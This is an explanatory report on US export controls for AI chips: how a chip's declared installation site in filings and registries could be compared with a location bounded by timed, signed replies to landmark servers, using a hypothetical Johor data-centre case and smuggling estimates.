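# Comparing the declared installation site of an AI chip with the location it attests

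## Why a regulator would compare two records of a chip's location

The United States limits where companies may send the most powerful AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers these export controls, has to enforce them long after a chip has left its seller, so it needs to know where the chip is. It could use two records. The first is a document, filed by somebody involved in the sale, that gives the site where the chip is or will be in service. The second is a measurement. Recent AI chips hold a secret key and can sign a reply to a distant server, and the time the reply takes puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server. Comparing the two records is still a proposal, and no regulator is known to do it routinely as of December 2026.

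### The chips and the controls

An AI chip here means a data-centre accelerator, a processor that does the many parallel calculations needed to train and run large AI models. Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, are typical. People in the trade call them GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. Buyers normally get them inside servers, commonly eight to a server, and install the servers in racks in a building with a large power supply.

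The controls on these chips date from October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the aim as keeping companies headquartered in China from getting the computing power for frontier AI, whether military or civilian. BIS has changed the rules many times since 2022, and the latest version took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying users with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS cites the risk of diversion as the reason for the requirement.

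A restricted destination is a country that a chip may not enter without permission. Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user that its export permission does not cover. The controls also address more than location. BIS (2026) presented the November rule mainly as a measure against remote access, in which a customer uses chips in a third country over the network. A location check cannot help against remote access, since the chip never moves.

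### From designer to user

In an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed to two features of the trade that make smuggling easier. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so US officers have few chances to intercept one. Designers also often sell through intermediaries, and each resale is an opportunity to divert the chip.

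*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips reach customers. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo put the chips into machines. A handful of large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, pass the machines on to a great many resellers, mostly small and spread around the world. The resellers sell the machines to the companies that will run them. Some customers buy directly from a server builder or from Nvidia.

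Responsibility weakens as chips are resold. Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what happens after a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. US law still binds the foreign reseller, but checking its books may require another government's help. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual method, in which a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. The import papers in such a case can be accurate when signed.

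### How many chips go astray

Tavenner's interview opens with an estimate, from an unnamed study, that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The closest match is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), whose central figure for those two years is 466,000 chips. A figure of 452,000 from Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk is also over 450,000, but it counts H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power in which one B200 counts as more than one H100.

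Epoch AI, a research group, used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. The first started with the diversions that indictments and journalists have alleged, about 157,000 chips in all, and adjusted for allegations that may be false and for undiscovered cases. The second multiplied a guess at the number of grey-market vendors in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by a guess at what each sells in a year (204 to 12,000 chips), then scaled the result up for chips that bypass the vendors. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

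Epoch AI also compared its results with Zakaria's and with an earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

| Estimate | Period | Chips, median (90% range) | H100-equivalents, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Zakaria | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
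| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The three estimates are not fully independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled the resale part of its estimate on the CNAS method. CNAS (2025) inferred a stock of around 100,000 H100s from 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and described its data as patchy and likely unreliable.

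Most of the remaining spread comes from uncertainty about how much smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise said it makes a big difference whether that share is 50% or 90%. With 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list, the total would be 314,000 if 50% went undetected and 1.57 million if 90% did. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 80% of diversion has been detected.

Even the visible part is uncertain, because two cases make up more than four fifths of it. The larger, about 80,000 chips, comes from the indictment of people at Super Micro. The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found the equivalent of some 86,000. It is unclear where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model allows for none having gone to China. Megaspeed says it takes its duty to obey US export law "extremely seriously",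 the Associated Press reported in 2026.

So the figure of 450,000 gives little more than an order of magnitude, but that is enough to rule out diversion being limited to a few shipments. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in trade data alone, and judged that such counts almost certainly understate the volume.

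### Why neither record is enough alone

A filing can be false from the start. Avellar and Grunewald note that people forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures, and they expect document checks to work only against smugglers of low to moderate skill. A filing can also become outdated, as in the shell-company method, when the chip moves without a new filing. Official trade statistics suggest how much records can differ from actual shipments. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, since two countries' trade figures often disagree for more ordinary reasons, but no one could have found it from one country's records alone.

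A measured location has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show whether the chip is allowed to be there. Suppose BIS learns that a chip is within 200 km of Singapore. That is fine if the licence is for Johor, but it would be a serious problem if the chip were licensed for Frankfurt. Avellar and Grunewald make the same point about human inspectors, who need a list of the chips that belong in a building to confirm that the right ones are there.

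The declared site is useful even for enforcing a ban on shipments to China, where an unlicensed chip is in the wrong place whatever site its owner filed. A delay rarely shows that a chip is in China, only that it is within some distance of a server. When that distance is large, the circle around the server covers both permitted and forbidden countries. The filing helps because a chip filed for a site next door to a server should respond to that server quickly, and a regulator without the filing would not know to expect a quick response.

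This is why the main proposals pair the measurement with a register. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argued early on that delay checks would be more useful to regulators if combined with a central chip registry. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, the September 2026 report behind Feldgoise's interview, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing and verifying each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands.

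No such system exists yet. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. According to Feldgoise, BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on buyers abroad. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in chip shipments, but only in selected ones already under investigation (OODA Loop, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*). Avellar and Grunewald class delay-based checks as "novel", meaning that export enforcement does not currently use them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is opt-in. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check, was one of three chip bills up for inclusion in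 the annual defence bill in November (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 3 December, lawmakers were still pressing for chip measures in that package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

### A chip filed for Johor

In a hypothetical case, a Malaysian cloud company wants a server for a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. The chip is one of eight B200s in the server. The company has no American parent, so under the November rule the exporter needs a licence. In the application, the exporter names the company as the user and gives the data centre's address, which is the chip's *declared site*. BIS grants the licence, and the server leaves its builder on day 0.

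For the next two months, BIS has only the filing. The server sits in a distributor's warehouse, goes on to a reseller, and then waits for the Johor building to get its power connection. A chip cannot sign anything without power and a network connection, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that the delay check would miss a diversion at this stage. A regulator that suspected every chip that did not reply would spend its time on servers in warehouses, so a workable scheme needs a *grace period*, a fixed time after a filing (say, 90 days) during which a missing or differing reply does not count against the chip.

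On day 60, technicians connect the server. A *landmark server*, a trusted machine at a known location, is in Singapore, 40 km from the building. It sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and this signed reply is an *attestation*. The landmark server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, assuming nobody has extracted the key. It also measures a *round-trip time* of 2 milliseconds between sending the number and receiving the reply. *Ping-based location verification*, often called delay-based, uses such times to estimate where a chip can be.

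The arithmetic is short. Assume that the signals run through glass fibre, where light covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so the chip can be at most

$$d_{\max} = \frac{200 \text{ km/ms} \times 2 \text{ ms}}{2} = 200 \text{ km}$$

from the landmark server. The true distance is 40 km; routers, detours and the chip's own signing time used up the rest. All of these add delay and none can take any away, which is why the measurement gives a maximum distance and no minimum.

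The *feasible region* is the set of all places consistent with the measured delays, here a 200 km disc around Singapore. Because the reply carries a valid signature, this region is also the chip's *attested location*. It contains the Johor building and excludes mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. It also contains all of Singapore and several Indonesian islands, which a licence for Johor does not cover.

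If the reply instead takes 40 milliseconds, the disc grows to 4,000 km and includes Shenzhen and Shanghai as well as Johor. This is a *mismatch*, meaning any result in which the attested location contradicts the declared site or doesn't settle whether the chip is there. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, needs at least 26 milliseconds to reply, so it could have produced the 40-millisecond reply. So could a chip in Johor, if the building's traffic took a roundabout route. It is a *false alarm* if BIS reports a mismatch and the chip is in Johor, and a *missed diversion* if BIS accepts 40 milliseconds as close enough and the chip is in Shenzhen.

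## What a filing says about where a chip is installed

In the Johor case, the exporter's application gave BIS a company and an address. BIS would need more than that to check a signed reply, because the application doesn't show which eight chips are in the server or from what day they should be in the building. A declaration is usable for the comparison only if it has four parts:

$$D = (i,\ s,\ p,\ [t_1, t_2])$$

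Party $p$ states that chip $i$ is at site $s$ from date $t_1$ to date $t_2$.

The identifier $i$ has to single out one chip. If BIS knows only that 64 chips went to Johor, it can't tell which chips should be replying from there. We assume that a regulator can match the identifier in the filing to the one in the chip's signed reply, for instance because the manufacturer keeps a list of which key belongs to which serial number.

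The site $s$ is a building, identified by its street address or coordinates. An inspector needs to know which building to visit, and some permissions cover one building but not the next. The delay measurement needs less detail. Signals travel at 200 km per millisecond, so an address that is wrong by 10 km changes the shortest possible round trip by at most 0.1 milliseconds.

The responsible party $p$ should be whoever controls the chip from day to day, since that company will know if the chip moves. An end date keeps a chip that changes hands from having two active declarations, one from each owner, at least one of which is wrong. The end date can stay open if $p$ must report a move.

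### The papers that go with a sale

BIS or the exporter receives three kinds of document before a chip arrives. The exporter applies for a licence. The exporter or its freight forwarder files Electronic Export Information (EEI), a shipment declaration, in a government computer system. The buyer signs an end-user statement declaring who will use the chips and for what purpose.

All three documents identify companies more directly than places. The export regulations distinguish the ultimate consignee, who receives the goods abroad, from the end user, who uses them, and either can be a company whose address is an office. An EEI filing gives the consignee's name and address and the country of final destination, but that address may not be where the chips are installed. The end-user statement is the most promising of the three because its signatory might know which data centre the chips will go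 to.

These filings don't list individual chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS can get quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings. In their procedure for on-site inspections, the company uploads an inventory with serial numbers beforehand, which suggests that BIS wouldn't otherwise have one. An exporter may also apply before the servers are built, when there are no serial numbers to give.

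EEI also misses most AI chips, because it covers only goods that leave the United States and most AI chips never enter the country. A server built in Taiwan and flown straight to Malaysia generates no EEI, even if the shipment needs a BIS licence.

Commercial records come closer to showing where chips are installed. A warehouse's receiving report can confirm that a shipment reached the licensed consignee and that the count matched the manifest. Companies keep these records, and BIS may review them, but Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically it does. The general recordkeeping rules don't require anyone to keep an inventory log.

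### Why shipments don't add up to a stock

Even a perfect set of export filings would answer a different question from the one a location check poses. The number of chips at a site on a given day is

$$N(t) = \text{all arrivals up to } t - \text{all departures up to } t$$

and export filings record mainly the arrivals. Avellar and Grunewald put it in terms of what the filings capture, which is cumulative shipments and not current inventory.

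Suppose the Johor company receives 1,000 chips in 2027 and 600 in 2028, then moves 400 to a second hall near Kuala Lumpur and sends 24 back as faulty. The Johor building now holds 1,176 chips, while the filings still add up to 1,600. Some departures do create a record, since a re-export to another country or an in-country transfer may need its own licence. But the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user, so a company that moves its chips between its own halls for the same work files nothing.

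Megaspeed is a real case of this gap, on a much larger scale, and its shortfall appeared only when Nvidia catalogued the sites.

Shipment totals are enough for some of BIS's other work. Licence conditions for chip exports to China, in the Federal Register (2026), cap a product's total shipments to China and Macau at 50% of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. An official can check that cap without knowing where any chip is installed.

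### Data centres with standing approval

One US programme comes much closer to a record of sites. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) status for data-centre companies that BIS has approved in advance. Exporters can send these companies controlled chips without applying for a licence each time. The approval can cover any country where the chips need a licence, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China.

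BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires a candidate to give its company address (not a post office box), all its other addresses in the country, and the address where the chips will be used if that is different. The candidate must also describe the security at each location that will house the chips.

The approval then covers specific data centres. The October 2024 text of BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* limits the chips to the user's "own facility" and allows a move within the country only to another authorised location of the same user. For these companies, unlike the Johor company with its two halls, moving a chip to an unapproved building is enough to break the terms.

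A validated user reports to BIS twice a year, by 15 July for January to June and by 15 January for the second half of the previous year. Each report lists the current inventory of items received, the dates of receipt and who received them, describes how the company is using its computing power, and lists its customers. Companies that re-export chips to a validated user file separate reports giving the user's name and address, the destination country, and the quantity, value and control classification of the goods.

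This gives BIS a responsible party, a set of approved buildings and some dates. The rule lists no field for serial numbers or for which chips are in which building. If a user has only one approved data centre, it has in effect filed a site for every chip it holds, but if it has three, each chip could be at any of them. BIS could fix both omissions by asking for an inventory by serial number and by hall, which a competent operator will already have.

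The reports can also lag by more than six months, since a chip that arrives on 2 January may not appear in one until 15 July. Users must promptly report any material change to what they told BIS in their application. This requirement should cover a new building but probably not every new server.

At the other extreme, some permissions name no site. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* lists organisations in the United Arab Emirates that may receive advanced chips without a licence. The July 2026 entries for G42 and its affiliate Core42, two Emirati AI companies, leave the address column blank, and the approval runs until April 2027. Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, are on a list with no address column. For these users, a regulator could check that a chip is in the Emirates but would have no declared building to compare its location with, and moving the chip from Abu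 Dhabi to Dubai wouldn't be diversion.

### What the November 2026 rule adds

The remote-access rule regulates data centres directly, so it at first looks like the natural place for a new site record. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send chips to a data centre in any country if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. From 2009 until this rule, BIS had held that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

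The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulations' measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s, at roughly 15,800 units each. It applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. An exporter can hardly apply this test without knowing which data centre the chips are going to. The test therefore gives exporters a reason to find out the site, but does not by itself require them to file it.

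According to BIS's summary, the exclusion for American-headquartered companies in the five newly covered countries applies only "provided certain reporting requirements are met". The exporter, re-exporter or transferor files these reports. Neither that summary nor Morrison Foerster's mentions an installation address or serial number in the reports, so they can't safely be treated as site records. Even if they do include an address, the seller will have filed it at the time of sale, and it will go out of date like any other export filing.

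Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold may be a more interesting source. They have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Their applications will describe chips already in racks, which ordinary export applications can't do. BIS could ask these applicants for a list of serial numbers by building, though its summary mentions no such list.

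### Proposed registries

Proposals for a chip registry go back at least to 2023, the year of the papers by Shavit and by Baker that IAPS credits with the idea. IAPS suggests that an entry might hold a unique identifier such as a serial number, the company that bought the chip, the "deployment location or country", and other relevant data. The "or" would allow an entry to give only a country. An entry that gives only Malaysia can't be used to check whether the chip is in Johor, and a registry of such entries would link each serial number only to a permitted country.

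Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners. They introduce it to support random return requests, in which BIS picks a chip and gives its user perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or similar office. For these requests, BIS needs to know whom to call more than it needs the chip's address. For delay-based checks, they recommend a registry that requires chips to be registered at specific locations. One database could easily serve both purposes, but a registry with only serial numbers and owners would be of little use for comparing locations.

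| | Chip identifier | Site | Responsible party | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Yes | Location or country | Purchaser | Not listed |
| Avellar and Grunewald, for return requests | Yes | Not listed | Owner | Not listed |
| Avellar and Grunewald, for delay checks | Yes | Specific location | Not listed | Not listed |

Dates would be easy to add, and without them nobody could apply a grace period. Extending the registry's coverage is harder. Avellar and Grunewald would like it to include re-exports from third countries, but they doubt that every government and re-exporter would cooperate, and resold chips are the most likely to be diverted.

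Nvidia may end up with a better list of installation sites than BIS. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been voluntary. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after shipment. However, this would be the seller's own record, and it would not legally bind customers to an address as a filing to BIS would.

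### Which address to file

The correct address to file is that of the building where the chip draws power. In ordinary business, an honest person might enter one of several other addresses instead. Whether that error causes a false alarm depends on how far from the filed address the measurement allows the chip to be.

Let $d$ be the chip's true distance from the landmark server, $r$ the radius of the feasible region, and $e$ the distance between the true site and the filed one. The filed site is at most $d + e$ from the landmark, so it must lie inside the feasible region whenever

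$$e \le r - d.$$

In the Johor case $r$ is 200 km and $d$ is 40 km, so an error of up to 160 km can't produce a conflict. A larger error may produce one, depending on its direction. The table applies this to the same chip and the same 2-millisecond reply, with approximate distances.

| Address filed by mistake | Distance from the Singapore landmark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's office in Singapore | 10 km | No conflict, and nobody notices the error |
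| Operator's other hall in Johor | 60 km | No conflict, and nobody notices the error |
| Operator's head office in Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | False alarm |
| Reseller's warehouse at Port Klang | 320 km | False alarm |
| London office of a bank that leases out the chips | 10,900 km | False alarm |

Giving the *head office* is probably the most common mistake, since companies put that address on every other form. The Kuala Lumpur row is less worrying because the operator can correct the filing once somebody asks. With the Singapore office, BIS's check would appear to succeed even though there are no chips at that address. The VEU application deals with this by asking for the two addresses separately, and any registry could do the same.

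A *rented hall* involves more companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. Speedmatrix also has reported links to Megaspeed in Singapore, according to *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (Hürriyet Daily News). A form about these chips could plausibly carry an address in Johor, Singapore or China, but the declared site should be YTL's building. The responsible party should be the company that runs the servers, because a landlord who supplies space and power may never see the chips' serial numbers. In this case, a correct address would not have revealed anything wrong, since the controversy is about who was using the chips.

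It is also unclear whether rented halls qualify under the data-centre version of the VEU programme. BIS allows holders of its older, general VEU approval to use goods at a facility over which they have "effective control", but the data-centre version uses only the phrase "own facility". A tenant might honestly believe that its rented hall qualifies and find that BIS disagrees. A landlord can also end the arrangement. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Malaysia advised data centres not to host or lease space to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed and five other companies after the United States blacklisted them.

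A reseller's warehouse can be the correct address on the day a chip ships, but not after the customer has switched the chip on somewhere else. A filing should therefore mark the warehouse as storage, with an end date, and the user should file the data centre's address as a new declaration before the chip goes into service. While the chip is boxed in the warehouse, it sends no replies, so there is no attested location to compare with the declared address.

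With a *lease*, the owner and the user are different companies, so a registry of owners would lead BIS to the bank in London. The filing needs to name the lessee's data centre as the site, the lessee as the responsible party, and the owner as a second contact. Leases at least have dates, but the likely mistake is renewing the lease without renewing the filing, which leaves the chip in the same rack with no current declaration. A system that treats an expired declaration as a mismatch would then raise a false alarm about a chip that hasn't moved.

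An operator with several halls should assign each chip to one of them. If it files only a list of halls, BIS can check only whether at least one of them lies in the feasible region. This loses almost no information when the halls are 20 km apart, since the delay measurement could rarely tell them apart. It loses much more when the halls are in Johor and Kuala Lumpur, because a chip that should be in one could be in the other without contradicting the filing. The November rule counts linked data centres together, which makes sense for measuring computing power, but an operator that did the same in a location filing would obscure which hall each chip should be in. Assigning chips to halls does create a clerical risk, since someone could file the Johor chips under the Kuala Lumpur address and vice versa.

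A filing can also contain honest errors unrelated to the choice of address. A Malaysian operator who writes 3/4/2027 means 3 April, but an American official may read it as 4 March and expect replies 30 days too early. A 90-day grace period would cover the difference. A mistyped serial number is more serious because it can belong to somebody else's chip. The Johor chip then has no declaration, and the other chip, which may be running lawfully in Frankfurt, will send replies that contradict a filing its owner never made.

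These mistakes also tend to affect many chips at once. IAPS expects that regulators would prefer to monitor groups of chips with the same buyer or shipper, and filings will probably cover such groups too. One wrong address on a filing for 1,000 eight-chip servers could produce 8,000 false alarms.

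## What a chip's location attestation establishes

The other record comes from the chip. One signed and timed reply establishes that a particular chip was within a certain distance of a particular server at a particular moment. A regulator has to infer everything else about the chip's location from such replies.

### One measurement, step by step

IAPS has outlined a protocol for AI chips, adapted from earlier research on checking where cloud companies store data. Before the four-step measurement begins, the manufacturer gives each chip a certificate, a signed statement that the secret key inside belongs to that chip. The owner then opens the data centre's firewall to the landmark servers, because firewalls usually block unsolicited incoming messages.

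1. The machine containing the chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark server.
2. That landmark server passes the machine's network address to other landmark servers within range of the place where the chip is supposed to be.
3. Each landmark server sends the chip a new random number (the *challenge*), times the signed reply on its own clock, and checks the signature against the certificate.
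4. The landmark server repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest round-trip time.

The challenge has to be new each time so that the chip can't have signed it before the clock started. Only the landmark server's clock matters, so nobody has to trust the clock in the owner's machine. Keeping only the shortest time is safe because each of the 20 replies gives a valid maximum distance, and the shortest time gives the smallest maximum.

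Step 2 makes the measurement depend on the filing. If a chip filed for Johor is really in Frankfurt, the landmark servers around Singapore will all get slow replies, which can't narrow down where the chip is. To find it, the regulator would have to try landmark servers elsewhere.

An ordinary processor in the same machine (the *host processor*, or CPU) handles the chip's network traffic, because AI chips are specialised for arithmetic and most can't run a protocol like this one. The host receives the challenge, passes it to the chip, collects the signed answer and sends it out. The owner controls the host, so the protocol can't depend on the host's software being trustworthy. Under IAPS's rule, the host may relay signed messages but must be unable to produce them, so it must not have access to the chip's key. If the host could answer by itself, the round-trip time would limit the host's distance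 but not the chip's. Some newer products put the two processors close together in one unit, which IAPS counts as extra protection because it limits how far apart they can be.

The reply locates the key, and it locates the chip only if the key has never left the chip. Each reply covers one chip, so the landmark server has to challenge each of the eight B200s in the Johor server. A determined owner can distort these measurements, so their value also depends on how well the chip and the protocol resist tampering.

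A regulator can't use this method to measure a chip's location without the owner's cooperation, because the owner has to open the firewall and keep the machine connected. IAPS's 2024 paper presents the method as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about location. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, likewise expect it to make compliance less burdensome, since owners could use it to show that they haven't diverted their chips.

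### From milliseconds to kilometres

Let $d$ be the distance between the chip and the landmark server, $v$ the top speed of the signal, $T$ the round-trip time and $s$ the time spent inside the machine. The challenge needs at least $d/v$ to arrive, and the answer needs at least $d/v$ to get back, so

$$T \ge \frac{2d}{v} + s, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad d \le \frac{v\,(T - s)}{2} \le \frac{v\,T}{2}.$$

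In a vacuum, light covers 300 km per millisecond instead of the 200 km in fibre, so the formula has two versions:

$$\text{maximum distance in km} = \frac{\text{round-trip time in ms}}{2} \times 200 \ \text{(fibre)} \quad \text{or} \quad \times\, 300 \ \text{(vacuum)}.$$

IAPS estimates the one-way delay as half the round-trip time, which assumes that the signal is equally fast in both directions. The maximum distance doesn't depend on that assumption, because the signal must take at least $d/v$ in each direction.

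Suppose a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore in 6 milliseconds. Half of that is 3 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 600 km from the server if the signal went by fibre, and at most 900 km away whatever route it took. A circle of either radius around the server contains Johor and Kuala Lumpur. The larger circle has 2.25 times the area of the smaller one and also contains Medan in Sumatra (about 625 km from Singapore) and Hat Yai in southern Thailand (about 730 km). Neither circle reaches mainland China.

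The fibre figure of 200 km per millisecond is the sensible default because most long-distance internet traffic goes by fibre. However, signals on a radio or satellite link travel at nearly the vacuum speed of 300 km per millisecond. Before stating as fact that a chip can't be in some place, a regulator should check that the place also lies outside the larger circle calculated from the vacuum speed. The fibre figure is also rounded down from about 204 km per millisecond. Using the more precise figure would increase the radius from 600 km to 612 km, so a site just outside the smaller circle can't be ruled out.

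At the signal speed in fibre, each millisecond that the host and the chip spend on the reply adds 100 km to the maximum distance, so a signature that takes 3 milliseconds adds 300 km. If the designer knows that the chip can never sign in less than 3 milliseconds, the landmark server can safely subtract 3 milliseconds from the measured time, which is the $T - s$ in the derivation. If the server subtracts too much, the circle will be too small and may exclude the chip's real location.

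IAPS would shrink the circles further by calibrating them against delays between landmark servers at known locations, but some circles would then be too small to contain the chip.

### Circles from several landmark servers

A chip that has answered several landmark servers must lie inside every one of their circles. If landmark server $k$ is at $L_k$ and measured a round-trip time $T_k$, the feasible region is

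$$F = \left\{\, x : \operatorname{dist}(x, L_k) \le \frac{v\,T_k}{2} \ \text{for every } k \,\right\}.$$

The table extends the Johor case to three landmark servers. The times are invented and the distances approximate.

| Landmark server | Round-trip time | Maximum distance | True distance to the Johor building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2 ms | 200 km | 40 km |
| Kuala Lumpur | 4 ms | 400 km | 270 km |
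| Jakarta | 14 ms | 1,400 km | 940 km |

The Kuala Lumpur circle removes Lingga, an Indonesian island in the Singapore circle about 490 km from Kuala Lumpur, but leaves Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam in the region. The Jakarta circle removes nothing, since every point in the Singapore circle is within about 1,100 km of Jakarta.

Suppose one circle has radius $r_1$ and a second landmark server is a distance $D$ from its centre. The circle around the second server removes part of the first only if its radius is less than $D + r_1$. Kuala Lumpur is 310 km from Singapore, so its landmark server needs a reply in under 5.1 milliseconds to narrow the area at all. To exclude the centre of Singapore, it would need one in under 3.1 milliseconds. A signal needs 2.7 milliseconds just to travel from Kuala Lumpur to the Johor building and back, which leaves a total of 0.4 milliseconds for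 routers, bends in the cable and the signature. So adding landmark servers helps only where some of them can get very fast replies.

It also matters which side of a border the landmark servers are on. A fast reply to a server outside China can show that a chip is not in China. A slow reply to a server in Shanghai can't show this, because a delay gives only a maximum distance. IAPS therefore wants landmark servers in the countries that legally receive many AI chips, with extra ones near sensitive borders, such as those between Taiwan and China and between South and North Korea. A reply that takes 200 milliseconds doesn't narrow down the chip's location at all, because the maximum distance is then 20,000 km, about half the Earth's circumference.

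Sometimes the circles have no point in common, which means at least one time, landmark position or assumption about speed must be wrong. The method IAPS favours for combining the circles can tolerate a certain fraction of faulty or compromised landmark servers.

### Three things called a location

A regulator that receives a record with a "location" column needs to know which of three quite different sources the entry came from.

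| Entry | Source | What the regulator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A place name | The operator typed it in | The operator |
| A city or coordinates | Somebody looked up the machine's internet address in a database | The database, and that the machine's traffic joins the internet near the machine |
| A feasible region | Landmark servers timed the chip's signed replies | The chip's key, and the positions and clocks of the landmark servers |

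The *typed-in* place is another form of declaration and can contain the same clerical errors as a filing. For example, an operator who installs Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software can label a machine with a "compute zone". Nvidia's *Inventory* explains that the service uses this label to group machines. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the label is optional, and the operator can overwrite or clear it with one command. This is reasonable for a label meant to help operators organise their own machines.

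An *internet address* belongs to a network and is only indirectly tied to a place. If a hall in Johor sends its traffic through a network hub in Singapore, a database may well place all the hall's machines in Singapore. IAPS groups address lookups with methods that use nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi routers, and gives the group an accuracy of about 50 to 500 metres in good conditions, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods. But it warns that the group relies on insecure protocols and infrastructure. Exact coordinates from an address lookup can therefore be weaker evidence than a delay-based estimate that covers a circle hundreds of kilometres wide.

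Satellite positioning is an alternative that can be accurate to about 3 metres, but the receiver needs a clear view of the sky. A chip inside a data centre doesn't have one, so the owner would have to install an antenna. IAPS also notes that equipment costing as little as $200 can fake a GPS signal. Galileo, the European satellite system, offers signals that a receiver can authenticate, and IAPS suggests them as a supplement for data centres close to a border.

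### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence records

A prototype has run the signed, timed exchange on Nvidia's H100, so the method doesn't depend on the newest chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is used on a far larger scale, but its published reports contain a different kind of location.

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring power, temperature and errors across a fleet of GPUs. It added that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology. The customer installs a program called the agent on each machine. Nvidia's *Architecture* describes the agent as running on the host and reading the GPUs through their driver. The agent sends the data to a service that Nvidia operates, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard.

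Two signatures are involved, and they cover less than they may seem to. The GPU makes the first one. According to Nvidia's launch post of May 2026, the agent collects measurements of the GPU's configuration, which the GPU signs using certificates stored on the device. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This check runs daily or on demand, but only on the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and on the later Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, without this check, so it has no signature from an H100.

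The second signature is Nvidia's, on an inventory report that lists the customer's machines. Nvidia's *Reports* says that anyone with the company's public key can verify that Nvidia's service produced the report and that nobody has altered it since. Nvidia recommends the signed version for audits and regulatory compliance.

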